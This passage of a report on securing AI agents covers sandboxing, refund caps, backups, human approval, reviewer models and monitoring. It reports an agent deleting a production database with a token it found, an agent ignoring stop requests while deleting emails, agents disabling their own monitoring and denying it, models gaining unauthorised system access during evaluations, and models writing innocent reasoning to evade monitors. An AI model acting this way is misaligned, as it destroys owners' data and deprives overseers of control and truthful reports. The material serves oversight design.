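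A service with no internet connection can cause the same problem if less protected machines also use it. Engineers therefore need to trace what each permitted service can reach. For the most dangerous work, they can give the sandbox its own fixed copy of the packages and no connection to the shared library.

The retailer could easily make a similar mistake by blocking the refund agent from sending email but letting it add notes to support tickets. The ticket system emails those notes to any address listed on the ticket. Podala Narasimha points out another way for data to leave that is hard to block, because an agent that uses an outside company's model has to send that company whatever the model reads.

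### Spending and rate limits

The way refunds are counted can weaken the retailer's cap of €100,000 in refunds per hour. If the counter resets on the hour, a fraudster can take €100,000 at 13:59 and another €100,000 at 14:00. Counting refunds over the previous 60 minutes prevents this. If the retailer runs five copies of the agent and gives each its own counter, together they can refund €500,000 per hour.

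A cap also needs to allow for legitimate peaks. The first working day after Christmas might bring four times the usual €33,000 an hour. The retailer can raise the cap for that day in advance, as long as only a person, not the agent, can do so. If staff instead raise it in a hurry and forget to lower it, the usual limit will not be in place when a fraud occurs.

Limits on repeated actions help guard against errors as well as fraud. Podala Narasimha recommends a circuit breaker that stops an agent after repeated refusals or failed repairs and passes the problem to a person. The refund agent could stop after three refusals on the same order, since by then it is probably stuck or trying to bypass a rule.

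### Backups

Backups can restore data that the agent deletes, as long as the agent cannot delete the backups too. The retailer should keep them in a separate account, with credentials that neither the agent nor its tools hold. A delay on deletion gives staff time to cancel a mistake before it becomes permanent. The retailer should also practise restoring the data, because a backup can look complete and still be unusable. Backups cannot recall a payment or a leaked file.

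### The PocketOS deletion

According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on Railway, a cloud service.

Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent had been doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file to send Railway the delete command. The deletion took nine seconds.

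PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. Crane wrote that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete data, and that every Railway token was "effectively root", with unlimited power. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway did offer tokens restricted to one workspace, project or environment, but this one covered the whole account. He conceded that the process for creating tokens had not made the choice obvious.

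The two accounts describe the same token, one by its purpose and the other by its scope, but they conflict on whether a narrower token was available. Crane was probably wrong that no token could be restricted, because Abdelwahab lists specific narrower ones. Those tokens limit where the holder can act, but none is limited to one kind of action, such as managing domains. A token restricted to staging might have prevented the database's deletion, but one that could manage the live site's domains might still have allowed it.

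Most of the other layers were missing or could not help. The agent could read a file containing a powerful credential and could connect to Railway. It sent the command directly to Railway's programming interface, which carried out deletions immediately, although Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. A rate limit would not have helped, because a single command did the damage.

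PocketOS had written rules. The agent later quoted one against destructive "git" commands, which act on a project's code history, and said it had broken that rule by deleting the volume. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model generated it in response to a question, after it had acted. But the agent's command was not a git command, which shows how easily a written rule can miss a case. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

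The backups visible to PocketOS also seemed to be gone. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and that the newest copy PocketOS could recover was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and the older interface had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane and Railway both say the data has been restored.

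More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Meanwhile, PocketOS helped its customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The data survived, but PocketOS had no recovery plan it could rely on.

Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API and delays the deletion of backups. These delays protect customers even when a token grants too much access, as long as somebody notices the deletion in time.

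### Two architectures

The PocketOS agent avoided the dashboard's safeguards by using another route. Podala Narasimha and Tallam both try to eliminate such routes, but they put the decisions in different places.

Podala Narasimha's design repeats important checks at separate points. If an agent tries to shut down every copy of a live service, the gateway blocks the request. If someone has misconfigured the gateway, the system that manages the servers still blocks it. The paper supports the design with a table that matches ten threats to the layers meant to stop them, and four imagined attacks. It doesn't measure how many attacks the design would stop or how much the design would slow an agent down. Its most useful proposal for testing is to switch off the upper layers and see whether the lower ones still prevent harm.

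Tallam puts the decision in one place. The architecture has five parts, or planes:

- The **reasoning plane** decides whether an action may go ahead. It considers the agent's plan, what has already happened in the session, and whom the agent is acting for.
- The **network plane** opens or blocks connections.
- The **identity plane** issues a temporary credential with only the permissions that the action needs.
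- The **endpoint plane** checks the machine on which the action will run.
- The **data plane** restricts which records the agent can retrieve.

By default, an action stops if any plane that must finish its check beforehand cannot do so. The reasoning plane can allow an action, refuse it, pause it, refer it to a person, reduce the agent's permissions, change the request, wait for a condition to be met or undo earlier steps.

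The reasoning plane can catch harmful sequences that separate checks would miss. An agent may have permission to read a confidential file and permission to email an outsider, but not to do both in one session. The design also limits delegation. If a chain of people and agents holds the permission sets K₀, K₁, …, Kₙ, the last agent can use only the permissions that appear in every set:

*K\* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ*

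If the refund agent uses a helper to examine photographs of damaged goods and gives it permission only to read them, the helper cannot make a payment, even if an attacker takes it over.

Tallam gives the example of a customer support agent that can issue refunds. The agent could easily evade a rule that requires approval for large refunds by splitting the sum into small credits. Tallam therefore ties approval to the ability to pay out value, whichever tool the agent uses. The retailer could likewise apply its €200 threshold to the total of all refunds, credits and vouchers for an order.

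Tallam built the decision-making core and tested it with a simulated agent and simulated planes. The core calculated permissions correctly for all 5,000 random delegation chains, taking an average of about 5 to 15 millionths of a second per decision. These tests don't show whether the complete architecture would stop attacks on a working agent. Tallam acknowledges that few agent systems let outside software inspect a plan before the agent starts acting on it.

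A single decision point sees more of the context, but an attacker who controls it controls every decision. Several separate checks are harder to defeat, but staff have to keep their rules consistent. The retailer can get much of the benefit of both if the gateway makes the detailed decision and the payment software enforces its own simple cap. Neither paper presents evidence that would justify a more elaborate design for refunds.

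### Limits for a scoring model

A scoring model cannot run code or look for stray credentials. Its boundary has to limit which facts go into it, which people it scores, and which decisions other software may make from its scores. A hypothetical lender, for example, might receive 1,000 loan applications a day.

**Inputs.** The lending software rejects missing, outdated or implausible facts before they reach the model. Suppose it accepts annual incomes from €8,000 to €150,000, and a data supplier starts sending annual incomes in a field meant for monthly ones, so the software multiplies them by 12. An income of €30,000 becomes €360,000 and is rejected, but an income of €12,000 becomes €144,000 and is accepted. The check catches most of the errors but misses those in the incomes of the poorest applicants, whom an unaffordable loan would hurt most. A second check could compare the day's average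 income with the previous month's.

**Population.** The lender built the model from the records of salaried employees, so its scores may be unreliable for the self-employed. The software therefore sends self-employed applicants to a loan officer, which makes them wait longer. If the delay becomes serious, the lender should collect the data needed to build a model that works for them.

The software may approve a loan automatically only if it is for €10,000 or less and the predicted chance of default is below 3%. Only a person may refuse a loan, because a wrong refusal may never show up in the lender's figures. A daily ceiling on automatic lending limits the loss if the model starts to underestimate the chance of default.

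Suppose 30 applications a day fail the input checks, another 70 fall outside the population, and 250 of the rest do not qualify for automatic approval. Staff must then decide 350 cases a day, which takes about 15 full-time employees at 20 minutes per case. The lender will feel pressure to widen the limits, but should do so only after checking how the model performs on the cases it would add.

The limits belong in the lending software, because the model will return a score for almost any numbers it receives. Other departments should not be able to request scores. If the marketing team starts using them to decide who sees an advertisement, the model is affecting people and decisions that nobody has tested it for. A sudden drop in the number of cases sent to staff, such as from 350 to 40, is a warning sign. The applicants probably have not changed that quickly, so someone should check whether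 a limit has stopped working.

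## Asking a person to approve risky actions

A person approves or rejects each tier 3 refund the agent requests, meaning any refund above €200 or to an account other than the card used for the purchase. This protects the retailer only if the system holds the refund until the reviewer decides and the reviewer can tell a bad request from a good one, which is much harder to ensure.

### How an approval works

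Suppose a customer asks for a €320 refund on a coat and wants the money sent to a new bank account. The gateway saves the agent's call as pending instead of forwarding it, and returns a message to the agent that no payment has gone out. The saved request has to survive a crash or restart. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business platform that stores halted calls and resumes them only from the stored record, once a person has confirmed. The platform also gives each action a unique key, so that a retry cannot make the same change twice.

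The reviewer's approval covers only €320, that order and that account. If the agent changes any of these, the gateway treats the call as a new request. The approval also expires, perhaps after an hour, because a shop might refund the coat at the till in the meantime. For the same reason, the gateway repeats its own checks just before paying.

Many tools let users approve more than one action at a time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that users of the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex can approve a single action or grant permission for a session or longer. Session-wide permission saves clicks, but it covers actions that nobody has seen yet. The study also warns against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence that a user wants automatic approval, since they may reflect habit or fatigue.

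The reviewer needs to know what an action will do, and the text of the action may not show this. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another, whose clean-up script is written differently, the same command deletes the source code.

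Caper is a system that runs each command in a sandbox, reports the effects to a reviewer model, and then keeps or reverses the result. Its test covered 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroyed a file and 102 matching tasks in which the same tool was harmless. When the reviewer model read only the conversation, it blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless tasks, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report of effects, it blocked the command in 1.0% of the harmless tasks, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The reviewer was a model, but a person who saw only the conversation would have no better way to tell the two kinds of task apart.

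Nobody can try out a payment and reverse it like this, but the retailer's payment software can do a dry run, which calculates the result without sending money. For the coat refund, the approval screen might show that the new account has already received refunds for four other customers, and that the bank cannot recall the payment once it is sent. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise suggests showing in the prompt whether the user could recover from the action.

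### Before, during and after

People can also oversee an agent by watching and interrupting it, or by checking its work afterwards. Approval beforehand suits single actions that nobody can undo. Interruption suits long tasks and repeated actions, where the first mistake does limited damage. For example, a refund takes about a second, which is too fast for a person to interrupt, but they can stop the agent before it issues a hundred more. Checking afterwards takes the least effort and suits actions that staff can reverse, such as labelling a support ticket.

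According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's browser agent Operator asked the user for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

Each form of approval has to work outside the model, like the limits in the previous section. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

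Developers seem to rely more on approvals, warnings and watching the agent than on logs and audits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions and 57% watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, but only 20% logged or audited its actions.

### When a review pays

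A review is worth its cost when it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs:

*error probability × loss × catch rate > cost of review*

The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses. If a wrong payment costs €200 and a review costs €1, a reviewer who catches every harmful request saves money once more than 0.5% of requests are harmful. With a catch rate of 70%, that threshold rises to about 0.7%.

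The refund agent's ordinary work is far from either figure. Of its actions, 0.05% are harmful, and each harmful action loses about €40, so even a perfect review would save an average of two cents per action. Podala Narasimha proposes human approval whenever an agent combines untrusted text, sensitive access and outside communication. For the refund agent, that would mean 20,000 approvals a day, or 667 hours of work at two minutes each.

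Sending 5% of requests to review means 1,000 cases and about 33 hours of work a day, enough for more than four full-time employees. The review would cost €1,000, while all ten harmful actions together cost €400. The queue therefore has to be much shorter, and harmful requests have to be much more common in it than in the rest of the agent's work.

Suppose 100 requests a day fall into tier 3, and one of them is a false claim that would cost the retailer just over €200. A reviewer who catches 70% of such claims saves about €140 a day. If the reviewer's work costs €100 a day, the retailer gains about €40. But if the reviewer also refuses 2% of the valid requests, and each refusal costs €20 in complaints and lost business, the retailer only breaks even.

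The formula is no substitute for the fixed limits on rare disasters. It also depends heavily on the catch rate, which organisations seldom measure.

### How often people catch errors

Automation bias and approval fatigue both reduce the share of risky actions that reviewers catch. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering one prompt after another.

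Users approved 93% of the permission prompts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

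Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

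Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with its own automatic reviewer. The testers also had little to lose, since they were not working on their own projects. An engineer protecting a company's live database would probably do better. But if the retailer's reviewers caught only 13.6% of harmful requests, review would be worthwhile only when at least 3.7% of all requests were harmful. If they caught 5%, at least 10% of requests would have to be harmful.

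Fatigue can't fully explain why people approve risky actions. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants in one group reviewed every action and blocked 59.6% of those that went too far. In a second group, a model approved eight of the permitted actions, leaving participants only 10 to review. They blocked 53.9%, so having fewer prompts brought no improvement. Some participants may have liked the extra actions. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce the trip publicly.

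A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they set 114 of the 140 to "ask". When asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, and their rules and refusals together blocked only 97 of the 245 unrequested actions. An "ask" rule postpones the decision to a busier moment, even though it seems cautious to the person writing it. The retailer should therefore decide as many cases as it can in advance.

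Errors that look like good work are especially hard to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that passed the available checks. They readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden ones while feeling highly confident, sometimes after running generic checks that could not have revealed the fault.

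Giving approvers more explanation may not help them judge an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that browses the web. In the last study, a redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the groups were small, but the results are a reason to keep the agent's own justification off the refund approval screen, or at least to put the payment records first.

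The retailer can't solve the problem by choosing conscientious reviewers either. Among the developers in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review.

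### Shorter queues and planted errors

Sending a reviewer more cases can let more harm through if the reviewer's attention runs out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of cases and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 50 cases, the best policy sent 72% of a deliberately difficult set of actions to review and let 22% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to review let 39% of the dangerous ones through. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it doesn't show where a real reviewer's limit lies. It does illustrate an attack the retailer should expect, in which a fraudster tires the reviewer with dozens of harmless requests before submitting the false one.

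The retailer can test its reviewers by planting errors, one of the remedies in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Staff add claims they know are false to the queue, and the payment software refuses to pay them whatever the reviewer decides. If reviewers catch 35 of 50, the true catch rate is probably between about 56% and 81%. If one request in 100 is harmful, reviewers must catch at least 50% of harmful requests for review to pay for itself, so this result would just about justify the queue before counting wrongful refusals.

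The same paper recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and keeping the decision away from anyone who benefits from an approval. At the retailer, that rules out a manager whose bonus depends on how fast refunds go out.

### A second model as reviewer

A model can review actions without tiring and at far lower cost than a person. Claude Code's auto mode, the default on most individual and team subscriptions since August 2026, uses a model this way. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. Nearly everything else goes to a separate reviewer model, which first gives a quick yes or no and reasons at length only about actions that this check flags. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which might lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and the material the agent has read, which might contain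 hidden instructions. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature. The agent works in a sandbox, and a second agent, instead of a person, reviews its requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the sandbox and its limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, so only three interrupted a person.

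The Codex reviewer approves about 99% of requests, an even higher share than Claude Code's human users. An approval rate therefore reveals little about the quality of a review. The errors matter more:

| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions; 10,000 ordinary actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode: 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not reported |
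| Auto mode: the commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Codex auto-review: synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% | Not reported |
| Auto mode: deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% overall; 70.3% of those it reviewed | 31.9% of those it reviewed |

Every row except the last comes from the companies that make the products. The 17% is also imprecise, because it represents about nine misses out of 52.

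The last row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which independently tested an early version. The researchers wrote 128 requests whose aim was clear but whose limits were not, such as a clean-up that didn't specify which files to delete. More than a third of the agent's changes never reached the reviewer, because the agent made them by editing project files. Ordinary work is less ambiguous, so 81% is not the miss rate to expect in daily use. But vague requests are common, and an agent is most likely to do more than the user intended when a request is vague.

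### Shared blind spots

Claude models review Claude Code's actions, and OpenAI's models review Codex's. Critics object that a reviewer trained similarly to the agent may make the same mistakes. If so, the reviewer's overall miss rate is misleading, because the cases that matter are the ones the agent has already misjudged.

Anthropic reports that, in most of the misses it examined, its reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Agents that exceed their instructions make much the same mistake.

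A different model is only a partial remedy, since two reviewers can share a blind spot when they see the same evidence. In the Caper experiment, Wu, Chen and colleagues used an agent from one company and reviewers from several others. With reviewers that judged by text, harm still occurred in 62.7% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks. When the researchers replaced auto mode's usual check with Caper and kept the same agent and reviewer model, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% because the reviewer could see the effects of the actions.

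People share some of these blind spots. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands in Anthropic's experiment, and the human testers caught only six of those. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Some of the commands were probably harder to recognise as dangerous. Multiplying the separate miss rates of a model and a human reviewer therefore overstates how much the reviewer will catch after the model.

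A reviewer model's blind spots could determine whether it is worth its cost to the retailer. Suppose the model checks every refund for half a cent, or €100 a day, and wrongly flags 0.4% of the valid ones. If it catches 89% of the harmful ones, it sends about 89 cases a day to a person, of which nine are harmful. Reviewing them takes three hours and costs €89, and a person who catches 70% of the harmful cases saves the retailer about €250. The net gain is about €60 a day. If the model catches only half of the harmful requests that the agent missed, the saving falls to €140 and the retailer loses money.

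Neither company claims that its reviewer model is fully reliable. Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewer approved commands after testers misled it, and that it offers no protection against a model that strategically hides its intent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The retailer should also have a person review tier 3 refunds, with the reviewer model as an extra check.

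### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Some organisations have a legal duty to provide human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

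Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. A provider can therefore combine approval, interruption and later correction, and a person does not generally have to approve each decision. But when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

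High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits, so the lender's scoring model is covered, but the refund agent probably isn't. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

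The article sets no minimum catch rate, so the lender could give its loan officers an override button and still not know whether they exercise any judgement. It could find out by hiding the model's score from them in a random sample of cases. If the officers refuse about the same share of applicants either way, but refuse far more low-scoring applicants when they can see the score, the score is swaying their decisions. The lender would then have to check those refusals against the applicants' files to learn whether the score improves or worsens the officers' decisions.

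## Monitoring the system in operation

Monitoring is used to find harm that gets past the earlier controls. For example, if a customer posts back an old jumper in place of a €65 jacket, the refund passes every check in the gateway and is too small to need human approval. The retailer can only discover the fraud later, perhaps when someone in the warehouse opens the parcel. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and strategies that nobody sanctioned.

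### What to record

Suppose a customer complains in March that a €180 refund from January went to a stranger's card. A log entry that reads "refund approved, €180" confirms the payment. It doesn't show whether the agent misread the message, the order record held the wrong card, or the gateway failed to compare the two. To find out, an investigator needs:

- the customer's message and every record the agent read, as they stood at that moment
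- the versions of the model, its instructions, its tools and the gateway's policy
- each tool call in full, with the agent's written reasoning if the supplier provides it
- the gateway's decision on each call and the rule behind it
- the name of anyone who approved the payment, and what the approval screen showed
- the payment software's reply and the time

The copy of the order record matters because staff may have corrected the card number in February. The retailer also has to save the model's output, since the model can respond differently if it receives the same message again. Every entry should carry the same case number so that an investigator can put the entries in order.

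If each refund takes up 50 kilobytes, the log grows by one gigabyte a day, which is cheap to store. Privacy is a bigger problem because customers mention illnesses and addresses in their messages. The retailer should mask card numbers, restrict who can read the log and delete old entries on a schedule.

The gateway should write the log, because an agent that wrote its own could omit or alter entries. Staff can then compare the number of payments in the log with the number in the payment software each day. If the payment software made 20,000 payments and the log contains 19,910, 90 payments went out by a route the gateway does not control.

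The lender needs a similar record for each applicant, with the applicant's data, model version, score, threshold and final decision. The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. A lender should keep them for longer, because many loans default after more than six months.

### Fixed rules

The simplest monitor is a fixed rule, such as the one in the shoe fraud that raised an alert when an account received its fifth refund. Rules need so little computation that they can run on every action, and the manager who receives the alert can see what caused it. But a fraudster who guesses the number can stop at four refunds and open another account. The rule will also flag honest customers, such as a family that orders every shirt in three sizes and returns the ones that don't fit.

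The retailer can run a proposed rule on last year's refunds to see how many alerts it would have raised. Rules work best for events that should never happen, such as a payment with no matching gateway record. A single such event justifies an investigation.

### Tests for drift

Drift is a gradual change in the cases a system receives or in how it handles them. Each case may look normal, so a monitor has to compare groups of cases.

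Banks often use the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far the current spread of cases has moved from an earlier one. The analyst sorts cases into bands and compares each band's current share, *a*, with its original share, *e*:

*PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)*

The hypothetical lender's model scores 900 applicants a day. This is how their predicted chances of default might change:

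| Predicted chance of default | Share at launch | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 40% | 30% | −0.10 × ln(0.75) = 0.0288 |
| 1% to 3% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Above 3% | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.0405 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0693 |

The lender's PSI of 0.07 would count as stable under a common rule of thumb, which treats a value below 0.1 as little change and one above 0.25 as a major change. But the number of applicants above the 3% limit has risen from 180 to 270 a day, and loan officers must handle all of them. At 20 minutes each, the extra 90 cases add 30 hours of work a day. The lender should choose its alert level based on how a given shift would affect its business.

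The rule of thumb also does not adjust for sample size. If the lender scored only 20 applicants, chance alone would produce an average PSI of roughly 0.1 with these three bands.

PSI compares two snapshots. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, follows a figure over time and adds up small excesses until they become hard to dismiss as chance. For a daily count *x* with a normal average *m*, the running total *S* is:

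*S today = max(0, S yesterday + x − m − k)*

The allowance *k* keeps ordinary variation from building up. Analysts often set it at half the rise they want to detect. The test raises an alert when *S* exceeds a limit, *h*.

Suppose the retailer normally receives 20 complaints a day about missing refunds and wants to detect a rise to 26. It sets *h* at 18 and *k* at 3, so only complaints beyond 23 a day add to the total. A supplier then updates the agent's model.

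| Day after the update | Complaints | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 + 25 − 23 | 2 |
| 2 | 27 | 2 + 27 − 23 | 6 |
| 3 | 24 | 6 + 24 − 23 | 7 |
| 4 | 28 | 7 + 28 − 23 | 12 |
| 5 | 26 | 12 + 26 − 23 | 15 |
| 6 | 29 | 15 + 29 − 23 | 21: alert |

A simple daily limit of 34 complaints, about three standard deviations above the average, would have missed this. Lowering *h* would trigger the alert sooner but cause more false alarms. With these settings, the test should give a false alarm less than once a year if complaints vary randomly around 20. That assumption would not hold at Christmas, so the retailer needs a separate average for the season.

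Neither test shows what caused a change or whether it is harmful. The lender's PSI might rise because an advertisement attracted younger applicants whom the model scores accurately.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A scoring model can also become less accurate without any drift in its inputs. If a large local employer cuts everyone's overtime, applicants may look the same on paper as they did last year but default twice as often. PSI would stay near zero. To detect the change, the lender needs data on loan outcomes, which could take a year or more to arrive.

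Missed payments provide an earlier signal. The lender can group loans by the month it made them and compare the groups at the same age. Suppose 1.2% of January's loans and 1.8% of April's had missed a payment by the end of their third month. With about 19,500 automatic approvals a month, that is a rise from 234 loans to 351, which is far too large to be due to chance. Comparing January's loans with April's on a single date would hide the problem, because newer loans have had less time to miss a payment.

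Refused applicants are harder to assess because the lender cannot see whether they would have repaid the loan. It could buy credit records showing how they later managed loans from other lenders, but this would leave out applicants whom every lender refused.

A more direct method, where lending law allows it, is to approve a small random sample of borderline applicants whom the lender would normally refuse. Suppose the model predicts that 12 of 100 such borrowers will default on loans of €1,000. If only four do, the model probably overestimates the risk of lending to this group. The test could cost the lender €12,000 if the prediction is right, and it could leave some borrowers with debts they can't repay, so the loans should be small.

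A benefits agency has a similar problem with claimants it wrongly refuses. Successful appeals reveal some of these errors, but the claimants who most need help may be the least able to appeal. The agency can have experienced staff re-examine a random sample of refusals without seeing the model's score.

### Classifiers and models that read an agent's work

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to estimate how likely an action is to be harmful. The retailer could train one on past refunds that staff had marked as valid or fraudulent. It might learn that a new account, an expensive coat and a change of address are suspicious together, although none is suspicious alone. It will be weaker on frauds that staff never noticed, because they marked those refunds as valid.

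Activation probes are classifiers that examine the numbers inside an AI model while it works, rather than its text. They add little computation because the model has already calculated the numbers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system with activation probes as its first layer. A retailer that rents its agent usually has no access to the model's internal numbers.

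A language model can instead read the whole record of a task, including the reasoning the agent writes before acting (its chain of thought). Suppose the agent writes, "The photo shows no damage, but refusing will prolong this chat, so I'll record the item as damaged." Its next tool call is an ordinary €60 refund with an accepted reason code. A rule or classifier that checks only the call has nothing unusual to detect.

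*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers invest in chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other methods, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. AISI's testing supports the warning, since *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents, including visible reasoning, are weakening.

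Penalising a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning can make the problem worse, because the model may learn to write innocent reasoning and misbehave anyway. Anthropic adapted one of its monitors for use during training to avoid rewarding evasion, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Letting a monitor read the agent's reasoning also conflicts with the design of Claude Code's auto mode, which withholds the agent's explanations from its reviewer. The reasoning gives the monitor evidence of intent, but the monitor may be misled by a bad justification. The retailer could run one monitor on the actions alone and another on the full record, and raise an alert if either finds a problem. This would catch more harm but also produce more false alerts.

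An agent must not have permission to change its monitor, whatever kind the organisation uses. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one of them later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Blocking an action or reporting it later

A blocking monitor examines an action before it takes effect and can stop it. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, defines offline monitoring as the review of actions after the agent has carried them out.

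Blocking can prevent the harm altogether, but the monitor has to decide quickly and with limited information. False positives also delay honest customers, about 200 a day if the monitor wrongly flags 1% of valid refunds. An offline monitor with the same error rate creates 200 alerts a day for staff to check, without affecting the customers.

An offline monitor checks refunds after they have been paid, so there is time to compare each one with the rest of the day's. If the retailer's monitor runs once an hour, the agent can make more than 800 payments, worth about €33,000, before anyone sees a report. The monitor can still help staff stop a fraud that is under way, but it can't prevent a single large loss.

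Anthropic changed how it monitors evaluations after three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. Previously, it monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of evaluation records afterwards. It has since added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it finds either, the classifier blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

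For the retailer, blocking makes sense for a few clear signs of serious harm, such as a new account that has already received refunds meant for other customers. Weaker signals can go to the offline monitor.

### Why most alerts are false

Two measures describe a monitor's accuracy. Of the actions the monitor examines, recall is the share of harmful ones it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones it flags. Most alerts about the refund agent would be false even if the monitor had 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

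The agent takes 20,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor flags nine of those. It also flags 1% of the 19,990 harmless actions, which makes about 200 false alerts. Only nine of the roughly 209 alerts, or about 4%, are for harmful actions.

In general, if *p* is the share of all actions that are harmful, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate:

*share of alerts that are real = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))*

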